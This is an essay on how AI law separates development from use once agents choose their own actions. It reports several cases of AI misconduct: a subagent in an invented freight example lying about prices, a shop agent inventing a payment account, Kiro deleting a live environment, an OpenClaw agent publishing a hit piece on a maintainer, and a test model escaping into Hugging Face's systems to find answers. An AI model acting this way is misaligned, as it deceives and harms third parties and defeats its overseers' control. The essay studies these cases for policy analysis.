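# Where Use Ends and Development Begins When AI Agents Choose Their Own Actions

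## How use and development are told apart, and how an AI agent works

In AI law and policy, *development* is the work of making or changing an AI model or system, and *use* is running a finished system for some purpose. *Deployment*, the step between them, is making the model or system available for use. Governments use these terms in AI rules to give some duties to the people who build a system and others to the people who run it. AI agents make the division harder to apply. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and tools without approval for each one. It therefore makes many decisions while running that a designer or user would once have made.

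The distinction between use and development is much older than software. Suppose a manufacturer builds a van and a courier drives it. People blame the manufacturer if the brakes fail because of a bad design, and the courier for speeding through a village. Some cases fall in between, such as when a courier overloads a van that the manufacturer advertised as fit for heavy loads. These cases rarely make people doubt the distinction, because the van makes no decisions. Everything it does results from how the manufacturer built it or how the courier uses it.

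### What the distinction is for

Policymakers use the distinction to assign duties, divide power between regulators, and decide when to assess each activity. In the van example, the manufacturer is responsible for the brakes and the courier for the speed. In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for new vehicles, while the states license drivers. The manufacturer has to meet those standards before it sells the van, but the courier's driving can't be judged until the van is on the road.

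AI rules use the distinction in the same ways, sometimes within a single bill. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the Great American AI Act, a US discussion draft from June 2026, gives an example of each. The draft would put duties on the companies that build the most capable models, such as publishing risk assessments. It would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but not state laws on use or deployment. It would also require developers to report on a new model before or when it is deployed. EU law separates the "provider" of a system from its "deployer", roughly the party that supplies it and the party that uses it.

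A single line between use and development may not serve all of these purposes well. The company best placed to prevent a harm may not be the one that a national government, rather than a state, should regulate, and identifying either company doesn't determine when to run a test.

### Four lines that go by one name

"Development and use" can also stand for at least four different contrasts, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

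A model is a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine which output follows from which input. A system is the model together with its instructions, tools, memory and interface. Building a system on top of a model is also a kind of making, though people who have the model in mind tend to equate development with training and treat everything built on top as use. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when a firm builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model, EU law regulates both the model and the system, and different companies may owe the duties for each. An agent counts as a system. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will usually have some form of interface, and an interface is a component of a system.

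The difference between model and system has practical consequences too. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, describes an early demonstration on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of the problems when it answered directly and 95.1% when software let the same model, with unchanged weights, work in repeated rounds. The second score was higher than that of the stronger GPT-4 answering directly. Safety may also depend on the software around the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks for agents that act in physical environments, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of underlying model did. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's behavior cannot simply be inferred from its bare model's answers to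 questions, though it acknowledges that its evidence is preliminary and the question still open. Even so, a regulator who has assessed a model has good reason not to treat the system as assessed.

Another way to draw the line is by release, counting everything before it as development and everything after it as use. This becomes unclear when there is more than one release. If a laboratory releases a model and a firm later releases a product that contains it, the firm's months of work fall after the first release but before the second. Some guidance includes a middle stage. The companion report on agents in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) divides an agent's life into design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring. It puts "least privilege", the principle that an agent should get no more access than it needs, under design and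 development, and puts interruptibility and human oversight under operation and monitoring.

Supplier and customer are commercial roles. A court can use the distinction to identify the parties to a contract, but a company can easily hold both roles at once, buying a model from one party and selling a product to another.

The last contrast is between a designer's choice and a user's choice. It applies to each decision separately, regardless of who made it or when. A supplier may leave a setting for the customer to fill in, and a customer may write instructions that shape what thousands of other people see. When something has gone wrong, this is probably the contrast most people care about, because they want to know who made the decision that caused the harm.

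The four ways of drawing the line can give different answers about the same system, as New York City's MyCity chatbot shows. The city launched it to help business owners with local rules, and it ran on outside companies' models. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, report that the city did so without enough testing on the subject matter, and that the chatbot wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. If the line is drawn around the model, the city was using AI, because others had made the models. If it is drawn at the chatbot's release, the missing tests were a failure of development, because they should have come before the launch. If it is drawn between supplier and customer, the city was again a user, because it was a customer of the companies behind the models. But the city also decided what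 the chatbot was for and whom it would advise, which are a designer's choices.

The city's single act therefore counts as use on two of the answers and as development on the other two. One of those answers would change for a business owner asking about tips, because the city was that owner's supplier. People who say that New York "used" AI and people who say that it "developed" an AI system may agree on all the facts.

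### What makes a system an agent

MyCity answered questions but did not act on the answers, so its output affected the world only through what people did with it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats systems of this kind as tools. People decide whether to use a model, select which one, and give it a narrow task. Kolt calls agents actors because they take the steps towards the goal themselves.

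Definitions of "AI agent" vary but overlap a good deal, and the Commission notes that the term has no legal definition in the EU. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. Nannini and colleagues list five features: an agent plans by breaking a goal into parts, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things beyond itself (by sending an email or executing a transaction, for example) and adjusts to the results. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes an AI agent from "agentic AI", which it generally takes to mean several agents that coordinate over longer periods. For *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the decisive feature is a loop that lets the system try something, see what happened and try something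 else, and a system without this loop does not count as an agent.

Liu shows what the loop changes by comparing an agent with a workflow. In a workflow, the developer codes the sequence of steps and calls the model at set points, perhaps to summarise a document or sort a complaint. In an agent, the model chooses the sequence, and the developer writes the conditions under which it may do so.

The *scaffold* is the software around a model that lets it call tools, keep memory and act in a loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that joins them to the model, while Liu calls the surrounding software a "harness". *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the assembly of the agent before the first request arrives, and "harness" for the software that runs afterwards, dispatching tools and enforcing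 limits. This distinction is a useful reminder that part of a scaffold is finished in advance and part of it works throughout the run, but the word "scaffold" can cover both.

### Once round the loop

Anthropic gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. Below, saying that the agent "chooses" something means only that the model's output, not the designers' code, determines what the software does next.

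The user provides the *goal*, generally in a sentence or two of ordinary language that leaves a lot out. Kolt discusses an agent instructed to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000, and asks whether any platform will do, when the agent should check back, and whether it may hand parts of the job to others. The instruction doesn't specify any of this, so it has to be decided some other way.

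Next the model produces a *plan*. For the receipts, it might plan to read each photograph, pull out the amount and the vendor, categorise the expense and file it. The model learned a general way of breaking up tasks during training, but it creates this particular plan, with its subgoals (intermediate aims), only after the run has begun.

The *choice of tool* depends on the scaffold, the user and the model. The scaffold sets the available tools, which here might include a file reader and the company's expense software. The user can often switch tools off. At each step of the run, the model chooses from those that remain.

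An *action* starts as a request in the output, and nothing happens until the scaffold carries it out. The scaffold can first check the request against rules. For example, the designers may have written a rule that holds every expense claim until the user confirms it. In Anthropic's products, users also set their own permissions. They might always let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. What the agent requests, and how it words the request, is again decided at run time.

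The *result* comes from outside the agent. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, for example, no one who built or instructed the agent chose that result. The scaffold adds the result to the text that the model will read next, and during a long run it may shorten the earlier history to make room.

The model then makes a *revised plan*. It may detect that it lacks information about the cap and ask the user whether to fetch the company's expense policy. The model chooses at run time whether to ask or guess, but training influences that choice. Anthropic puts its models into ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause. The loop repeats until the task is done, the agent needs a person, or it reaches a limit. Every harness that Liu reviewed limits the number of rounds.

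Training, the scaffold and the user each fix something in advance, and run time supplies the rest, but these stages overlap. Many agents read "skill files", plain text files of instructions that the scaffold places before the model. Anyone who edits such a file changes the agent's behaviour without retraining the model. Liu counts this as an advantage, because people who know an institution's rules can write them into the agent. But if the agent has permission to edit the file, a choice it makes in one run becomes part of the scaffold for the next. Liu lists this kind of drift among the risks.

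Agents can also delegate part of their work to other agents, called subagents, which blurs a different boundary. AutoGPT, an early agent from 2023, could already start subagents, and Anthropic describes the same practice in its current products. A subagent follows the same loop but gets its goal from another agent, so no person fills the user's place in the loop.

### The freight example

In an invented example, a laboratory trains a model, and a software firm builds a scaffold around it and sells the result as a purchasing agent. A distributor, which ships goods to shops, buys the agent, and a manager there instructs it to cut freight costs by 8%. The manager doesn't say how, and the settings let the agent work without approval for each step.

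1. The agent decides to renegotiate the distributor's contracts with its carriers. It could have combined shipments or moved goods to slower routes, and the instruction would have allowed either.
2. It connects a rate-comparison tool to look up what carriers charge. Nobody had listed this tool, neither the firm when it built the product nor the distributor when it set the product up.
3. It writes a script that sorts carriers' quotes, and saves the script for reuse. Later runs will start with the script already in place.
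4. It starts a subagent and instructs it to negotiate with the carriers.
5. The subagent quotes one carrier a lower price from a rival. The price is false. The carrier cuts its own rate to keep the business, and loses money on the contract.
6. In a variant of the story, the agent also fine-tunes a small model on records of past negotiations. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, so this step changes a model's weights.

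*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives creating files and delegating tasks to other agents as ordinary examples of how an agent interacts with its environment, which covers both the script and the subagent. The case is awkward because no person in it decided much. The laboratory had never heard of the carrier. The firm wrote the conditions under which the agent could connect tools and start subagents, but it did not pick this tool or draft the subagent's instructions. The manager wanted cheaper freight but did not ask for a lie to get it.

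In the van example, each event could be attributed to the manufacturer or the courier. Which of these six steps are use of an AI system, which are development, and who is the user or developer in each?

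## How much deployed agents decide without a person

In the freight example, the manager left almost every choice to the agent. Real agents usually get more direction. The best evidence comes from coding agents, where people mostly choose what to do and the agent chooses most of the steps. But some agents work for long stretches, or start on their own when an email arrives, and nobody directs them while they run.

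### How long agents run, and who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 from two sources. The first is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which Anthropic can follow through a whole session. The second is Anthropic's API, through which other firms' software calls its models. The API data covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic sees it one tool call (a single request to use a tool) at a time and cannot reliably tell which calls belong to the same run.

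Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

These times are a weak guide to how much the agent decides. A faster model makes the same choices in a shorter turn, and several subagents working at once shorten it further. The times also don't show what the models could do if people let them. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, though it warns that METR's figure measures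 task difficulty while its own measures elapsed time.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures this more directly by counting decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took around ten actions per prompt, and occasionally more than 100.

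Prompts from people the model rated as experts in their task led to about twelve actions, compared with five for novices. Someone who knows exactly what they want can hand over more work at once, so more actions per prompt did not mean a less engaged user.

Claude Code's users mostly make planning decisions themselves and mostly leave execution decisions to the agent. The freight agent's choice to renegotiate contracts is a planning decision, while writing the script is an execution decision, so the manager delegated more than the average user does. Still, an agent that makes 30% of the planning decisions does much more than carry out orders. Anthropic also excluded from the average sessions in which no person takes part, although these are a substantial share of activity and one would expect them to have the least human direction.

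It's also unclear how far figures from coding apply elsewhere. Programmers can test code before they release it, but a price quoted to a carrier takes effect at once. About half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API data came from software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Claude scored groups of similar actions in that data from 1 to 10 for autonomy, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently. One group outside coding, trading cryptocurrency for profit, averaged 7.7, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

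OpenAI has published similar data on Codex, its agent for coding and office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person over eight hours. This is again an estimate of human working time, and the agent may have finished much sooner.

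Inside OpenAI, the heaviest 1% of users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026. Nobody can follow 60 hours of work in a 24-hour day, so much of it must have gone ahead unwatched, even if someone checked the results. OpenAI's staff are not typical users, since they have no usage limits and know the models well. Buteau's *Agentic AI turns work into delegation* reports from the same research that about two thirds of outside users did not run agents in parallel. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active individual users of OpenAI's products had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users on business accounts.

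### How often people approve or step in

When Anthropic collected the data for its February study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

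The agent also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. So people may have made some of their 70% of the planning decisions because the agent identified a choice and asked them to make it.

In the API data, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes detected a person where there was none. The estimates may also miss some involvement, since a customer's staff could review an agent's work later without Anthropic seeing it.

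Newer figures suggest that a person's involvement is often slight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with those requests switched off. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they pay much more attention to the plan than to each step. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings suggest.

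Anthropic has since changed the default. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of its plans start in "auto mode", in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) allows or blocks each action. After a block, Claude usually tries another approach or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the product again prompts the user about each action.

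Under the old default, the user decided whether an action went ahead, however hastily. In auto mode, software that Anthropic built makes most of those decisions. The developer's choices now shape more of each run and the user's shape less, without any change to the model's weights. The February figures therefore describe a product that many people now use differently.

### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. It describes five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The paper uses "operator" to mean a person who steers the work step by step, which is narrower than the usual legal meaning of a party answerable for running a system.

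The table gives an example for each level. The examples for levels 1 and 2 come from Feng and colleagues, and the rest come from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* documents 30 products from public information as of the end of 2025.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work, and the agent helps on request | Microsoft Copilot |
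| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's views along the way | Agents built with Salesforce's Agentforce |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks the user only when it is stuck or before certain important actions | ChatGPT Agent, at its most autonomous |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can only watch or switch it off | Perplexity's Deep Research |

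Many products cover several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to level 4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, works at levels 4 and 5, and users can't easily steer it once it has started on a request. Claude Code in auto mode seems closest to level 4, since it mainly turns to the user when it is stuck, although a user who is watching can still interrupt. The freight agent would be at level 4 or 5, depending on whether it would have consulted the manager about an obstacle.

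The business platforms are the most interesting for the line between use and development. A customer's employees make most of the decisions while designing an agent, choosing its triggers, tools and limits, but the agent may then run at levels 3 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets a company fill in a template for an agent, which can then start whenever a record changes and finish the job with no one involved. The company's employees make all their choices before the run begins. The platform's supplier would call them users, although they do much of a designer's work.

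The index can't show how common each level is. Staufer and colleagues included only products that could reach at least level 2, and they relied on what companies had published, without testing the agents.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. A developer can build a level 1 agent or a level 5 agent from the same model and tools. Anthropic holds that the model, the user and the product produce autonomy together, and its data support this, because people using the same product supervised it to very different degrees. But the designer still decides how much control the user can have. Claude Code lets users approve each step, whereas Comet gives them little opportunity to intervene. If so, an agent's freedom to act alone depends partly on development and partly on use, even before it has done anything.

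### Four cases

Identifying who made the choice behind a particular harm requires studying individual cases, because usage data can't show it. The questions for each case are who set the goal, who chose the harmful act, and whether the system was in development or in use at the time.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that a Claude model ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave the agent the goal of making a profit. The agent looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. It priced metal cubes below what it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Customers talked it into some generous discounts, but no one instructed it to sell at a loss or invent an account.

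The damage was small and fell mostly on Anthropic, though customers were spending real money whether the shop was development or use. Which it was depends on whether one looks at the model or the shopkeeping system built around it. The model was already on the market, so the companies were using a finished model. The system was an unreleased experiment that Anthropic ran to learn how such agents fail, which is a normal part of development.

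Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025. That December, a service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was interrupted. According to The Decoder's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a system customers used was then down for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

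Amazon rejected this description and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", in a statement quoted in Tech Edition's *Amazon AI tool linked to reported 13-hour AWS outage*. It said the incident affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one region. Amazon also said, according to the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. According to the same report, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would have.

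The two accounts can both be true, because Amazon explains why nothing stopped the deletion and the newspaper's sources describe where the idea came from. If they are, engineers set the goal, the agent chose to delete, and a person's mistake with the permissions let it happen. The system was clearly in use, since engineers were running a released product on a live service.

Amazon both developed and used Kiro, so the label "user error" kept the blame within the company. If an engineer at a customer company had set the permissions too broadly, the same label would have shifted the blame to the customer.

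**The attack on a maintainer.** Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The project requires a person who understands any new code to take part in submitting it. In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him describing the closure as routine. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents on one's own computer. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh.

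To write the post, the agent went through Shambaugh's earlier contributions and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. It later published an apology, which Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* also reports. At first no one claimed responsibility for the agent. Shambaugh later wrote that the person running it had contacted him anonymously and denied ordering the attack.

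If that denial is true, a person set the general goal of contributing code, and the agent chose to attack someone who was obstructing it. The denial is hard to check because only the person running the agent knew its instructions. The agent was in use by any of the usual tests, since it ran on released software and acted on a public website. It also had a user, but for some days outsiders could not identify them.

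Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an AI agent had breached some of its systems. It said it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI said its own pre-release models had caused the incident during an evaluation of their cyber capabilities (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards of the model under test. The model got out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where it could find the answers to the test.

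OpenAI set the goal of solving the test's problems and chose to run the test without safeguards, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) presents the company's findings on what went wrong and describes steps to improve security, monitoring and alignment.

The three earlier cases involved a released model or product, so a person was in some sense using AI. Here the model was unreleased and no member of the public had given it a task, so the harm to an outside company came entirely from development. OpenAI's own staff could be called users because they ran the model for a purpose, but that definition would make every test a use, along with much of what developers do before release. If use instead begins at release, a law that regulated only use would not have covered this test.

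## Regulating use instead of development

Some people want the law to leave development alone and regulate only what people do with AI. Matt Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, made the case as a new Congress and many state legislatures were starting work. He works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI causes harm when people use it to do harmful things.
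2. Existing law already applies to those people, whatever tool they use.
3. Rules on development are hardest on small companies, and they don't stop anyone from misusing a finished model.
4. Lawmakers should therefore regulate the use of AI and not its development.

Perault compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers don't write separate rules on how to make hammers. He also compares AI to internet protocols such as TCP/IP, the shared technical rules that computers use to exchange data. US lawmakers put no duties on the people who developed the protocols, but anyone who used them to break the law was still liable.

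The existing laws he means cover fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive business practices. He points out that "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". He accepts that governments may need to train prosecutors and help agencies share information. He would also accept new laws if they respond to risks backed by evidence and their benefits outweigh their costs.

He argues that large companies can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on compliance, while startups can't and already struggle to pay for computing power and skilled staff. If rules drive startups out, consumers will have fewer products to choose from. A rule about how engineers build a model also doesn't change whether a criminal who uses it for fraud is liable.

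Andreessen Horowitz makes money by investing in technology companies, including startups, so it stands to gain if they face fewer rules. (According to a notice under the post, posts express their writers' views and not the firm's.) This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it gives readers some reason to want figures for what development rules cost a startup, and Perault gives none.

His idea of "use" also includes some development. In his account of the internet, the law applied to browsers and websites, which people also had to develop. He excludes only the underlying technology, so building a product on someone else's model counts as use. In the freight example, he would regulate both the software firm and the distributor, and only the laboratory would be free of special rules.

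### Perault's argument applied to agents

All of Perault's examples involve a person who means to do wrong, such as someone who uses AI to share intimate images without consent. The freight example has no such person, because nobody asked the subagent to give the carrier a false quote.

The harm still came from use in a loose sense, because the carrier would have lost nothing if the manager hadn't set the agent to work. But people blame the attacker rather than the hammer because the attacker chose where to swing and the hammer contributed nothing to that choice. The comparison is weak here because the manager chose only a goal, and the lie came from a model that the laboratory had trained, running in a scaffold that the software firm had written. The comparison with email is also weak, because the model wrote the message, whereas an email protocol only delivers what the sender wrote.

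Lawmakers do regulate how companies make some products. The courier's van must meet safety standards because a badly designed van can hurt people even when the courier drives well. An agent that lies when told to save money seems more like a van with bad brakes than a hammer.

Existing law doesn't fit these cases as well as Perault suggests, either. Fraud generally requires that someone knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Neither the manager nor anyone at the software firm knew about the quote. In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation raises a similar problem about discrimination. Few AI systems discriminate because someone designed them to, so nobody may be liable under a law that requires proof of intent.

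Lawmakers can write laws that don't depend on a person's intent. One version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most capable models, does this in its definition of "critical harm", which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. The definition includes harm from a model that acts "with no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. But the harm must involve at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, so a false freight quote would not qualify.

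If better training makes a model less likely to lie, a rule about training could prevent harm that no one intended. In such cases, the objection that development rules don't stop wrongdoers has little force. The cost to small companies is a more serious objection, but lawmakers can exempt them, as the draft Great American AI Act does. Its duties for "frontier developers" apply only to companies that have more than $50 million in revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's *Section-by-Section Summary* puts the threshold for the heaviest duties at $500 million. The software firm in the freight example trained no model, so it would owe none of these duties.

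The best defence of Perault's position is that the manager is still a user who chose to delegate. The manager gave the agent the job, let it work without approval for each step, and stood to benefit from the savings. Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, can cover this case without proof that the manager wanted the agent to lie. The carrier would have to show that a careful manager would have checked what the agent was telling carriers or restricted what it could send. Amazon similarly blamed the Kiro outage on the permissions a person had set, not on the agent's decision to delete.

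Regulating use can improve development even without rules for developers. If companies that run agents have to pay for the harm their agents do, they'll prefer agents that do less harm, and developers will have a commercial reason to build them.

But negligence depends on what a careful person could have foreseen. A distributor can't inspect the training of the model it relies on, and it may have had no warning that the agent would invent prices. If the manager took every sensible precaution and the agent still invented them, the carrier bears the loss. Courts also often limit negligence claims when the loss is purely financial, as the carrier's was. A claim also needs a defendant, and for some days the public didn't know who was running the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer.

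OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is an even harder case for Perault's view, because there was no separate deployer. Laws against breaking into computers apply to a company both before and after a release, so his approach offers some recourse. But a rule to prevent another breach, perhaps by requiring companies to isolate their tests better, would regulate development.

### Faults that only training can fix

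ARI argues more directly against the idea that law should leave development alone. Companies that deploy a model usually have no access to its training data or weights, so they can't fix faults in them. ARI adds that the developer's records are often the only evidence of what went wrong.

If the distributor finds out about the false quote, it can instruct the agent not to lie, insist on approving each message, or buy a different product. The software firm can do more, such as adding a check that blocks any outgoing message in which a rival's price doesn't match the results of the rate-comparison tool. That would have caught this lie, but it wouldn't catch a false promise about how much freight the distributor will ship next year, or a set of true statements arranged to mislead. A scaffold can block the kinds of act its designers anticipated, but making the model less inclined to deceive in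 other situations probably requires training it differently.

If the law can't regulate development, a state has few ways to address such a fault. ARI gives the example of a hiring model that treats workers unfairly. A state could ban employers from using AI in any employment decision, but ARI calls this blunt and unlikely. In the freight example, a state could ban agents from negotiating prices, but this would also stop agents that negotiate honestly.

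ARI overstates its case when it claims that "all core safety work" happens in development. Yin and colleagues found that an agent's architecture mattered more for safety than the choice of model, and Anthropic now relies on a classifier outside the model to block risky actions in Claude Code. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay from the newsletter Out of Control, lists many other measures a company can take without changing the model's weights, including output filters, instructions to the model, parental controls and human review. Some deployers can also fine-tune the models they use, especially if the weights are public.

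Still, ARI can answer Perault with the weaker claim that some serious faults remain after the deployer has done everything it reasonably can. The agent's tendency to deceive looks like one of them. If so, some government has a good reason to regulate development, though this doesn't settle which government should do it.

### From a moratorium to a draft law

In US politics, the distinction has lately mattered most for that second question. The federal government can preempt (override) state laws, and Congress and the White House have been trying to decide which state AI laws to preempt.

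Early attempts to limit state AI laws didn't separate development from use. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws that restrict AI. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the proposal as covering AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. Its supporters cut it to five years, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

The White House then tried other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework, a set of nonbinding recommendations to Congress that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic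 Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, so any lasting change would have to come from Congress.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal government would regulate the companies that develop the most capable models, and in exchange the states would lose the power to regulate model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over this preemption clause.

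Perault therefore uses the distinction to argue that governments should keep out of development, while the draft's sponsors use it to decide which government should regulate development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026), a legal researcher who works on AI safety, gives a good reason for choosing the federal government, arguing that states lack the staff and expertise to run complicated audits of technology companies based elsewhere. Development also happens at a handful of companies whose models are available everywhere, whereas a state can directly observe how local employers and landlords use them.

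### What the draft counts as development

The text of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* has a section on preemption, Section 121. It would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* quotes the definitions on which this depends:

- A **model** is "the set of parameter values or weights" that defines a mathematical function learned from data. The draft defines "artificial intelligence" separately, as a system.
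- **Development** means acts "performed or directed by a developer" on a model "prior to its deployment". The examples are setting the objectives of training or fine-tuning, doing the training or fine-tuning, substantially changing the weights in some other way, and deciding whether the model is safe or capable enough to deploy.
- To **deploy** a model is to make it available "for use, copying, or combination with other software".

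Another clause preserves state laws on activities that occur "upon or after the deployment" of a model, specifically including laws on offering or using any system, product or service that contains a model or derives from one. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that the draft would leave general laws in place, such as those on civil rights, labour, copyright and privacy, as well as common-law claims. The carrier could therefore still sue for negligence, and for product liability if it had grounds.

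The draft combines two of the ways of telling development from use. An act counts as development only if it concerns a model, not just a system, and comes before release. The software firm may spend a year building its purchasing agent, but the laboratory has already released the model, so the whole year falls after deployment and the states could regulate all of it. This is close to where Perault draws his line.

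SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, defines "deploy" similarly, in text that Counsel Stack also reproduces. Under that definition, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. So a laboratory that lets outside testers evaluate an unreleased model hasn't deployed it. OpenAI hadn't deployed its models either when they broke into Hugging Face, although they were already affecting another company's computers.

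The draft would also leave a gap between the federal and state rules. According to Trahan's office, the federal duties concern catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. An agent that lies to freight carriers doesn't pose that kind of risk. For three years, no state could pass a law specifically requiring laboratories to train models not to deceive trading partners, and the draft wouldn't require it either. States would have to rely on general law and on rules for the companies that build and run the agents. ARI's objection seems strongest here, because the draft would prevent states from addressing this fault during development, the only stage at which anyone could fully correct it.

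### Which state laws would fall

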